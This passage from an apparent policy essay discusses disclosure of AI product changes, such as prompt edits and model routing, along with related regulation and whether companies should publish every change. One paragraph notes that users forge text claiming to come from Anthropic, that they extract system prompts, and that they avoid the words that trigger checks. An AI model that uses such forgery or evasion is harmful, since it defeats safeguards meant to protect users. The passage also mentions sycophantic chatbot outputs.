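| GPT-4o messages rerouted to GPT-5, September 2025 | No notice | Arguable |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | No notice | Notice, if the loss was material |

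Even on the broad reading, the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change as harmful, so a contractor that takes a month to notice a fault would still be on time.

In June, GSA rewrote the March version of the clause after objections from industry. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version applied only to language models that process government data, protected trade secrets from disclosure, and set separate obligations for companies that adapt a model through system prompts. GSA then issued a final text that incorporated some public comments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

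In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release and for companies to notify users exposed to harmful answers. These requests concern what a chatbot tells people, so they would apply equally whether the harmful answers came from a retrained model, an edited prompt or a faulty router. The letter creates no new legal duty, so the attorneys general would have to sue under existing laws, such as those on consumer protection.

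None of these authorities seems to have announced a penalty over a prompt edit or a routing change. Most of the known faults date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could issue fines under the AI Act's rules for these models. Enforcement may increase, as Crowell & Moring report that New York's attorney general announced a unit on 17 November 2026 to enforce the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

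### Should companies publish every change?

The best argument for publishing every change is that it saves people time. A user who sees that the default effort setting changed on 4 March can try the old one before spending a day looking for a bug in their own code. Researchers could tell whether two experiments used the same version of the product. Publication may also discourage instructions that a company would be embarrassed to defend, such as xAI's order to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk.

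Companies reasonably worry about misuse, since someone who knows exactly which words trigger a check can avoid them. The Opus 5 prompt also warns Claude that users can add text to their messages that claims to come from Anthropic, and knowing the real wording of a reminder would help someone forge one. But users regularly extract prompts, so keeping them secret offers little protection. Secrecy works better for classifier thresholds, which nobody can obtain just by asking the model. A company could publish its prompts and, for classifiers, announce only that a threshold has changed and roughly how many more requests the classifier now flags.

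Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason not to publish a chatbot's general instructions. Anthropic has published its core prompts for two years and OpenAI publishes those for Codex, so both evidently consider the disclosure acceptable. The objection is stronger for a small company whose product is little more than someone else's model with a carefully written prompt.

Most people would never read such a log. Spending five minutes on each of the 157 Claude Code versions in Piebald's collection would take 13 hours. That is a good reason not to notify users of every edit, but a log is useful even if nobody reads it until something goes wrong. Willison's summaries also show that software can do most of the reading. Companies could log every change and notify users only when they replace the model or knowingly reduce quality. The log would still cover edits that nobody expected to cause harm,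 such as the caching change in Claude Code.

Immediate publication could also distort a company's tests, because people who know that something has changed may start to find faults. A delay of a few days would avoid much of this, but users would lack the explanation when they most needed it.

A company could avoid part of this conflict by labeling each answer with a version code that changes whenever the prompt, settings or serving software changes. The code wouldn't reveal their contents, but two users with different results could compare codes to see whether they had used the same version. In 2023, OpenAI added a limited form of this to its API, a field called `system_fingerprint` that identifies the configuration of its servers. Users of ordinary chat apps would benefit more, since they can't pin a model or read the technical details of a response.
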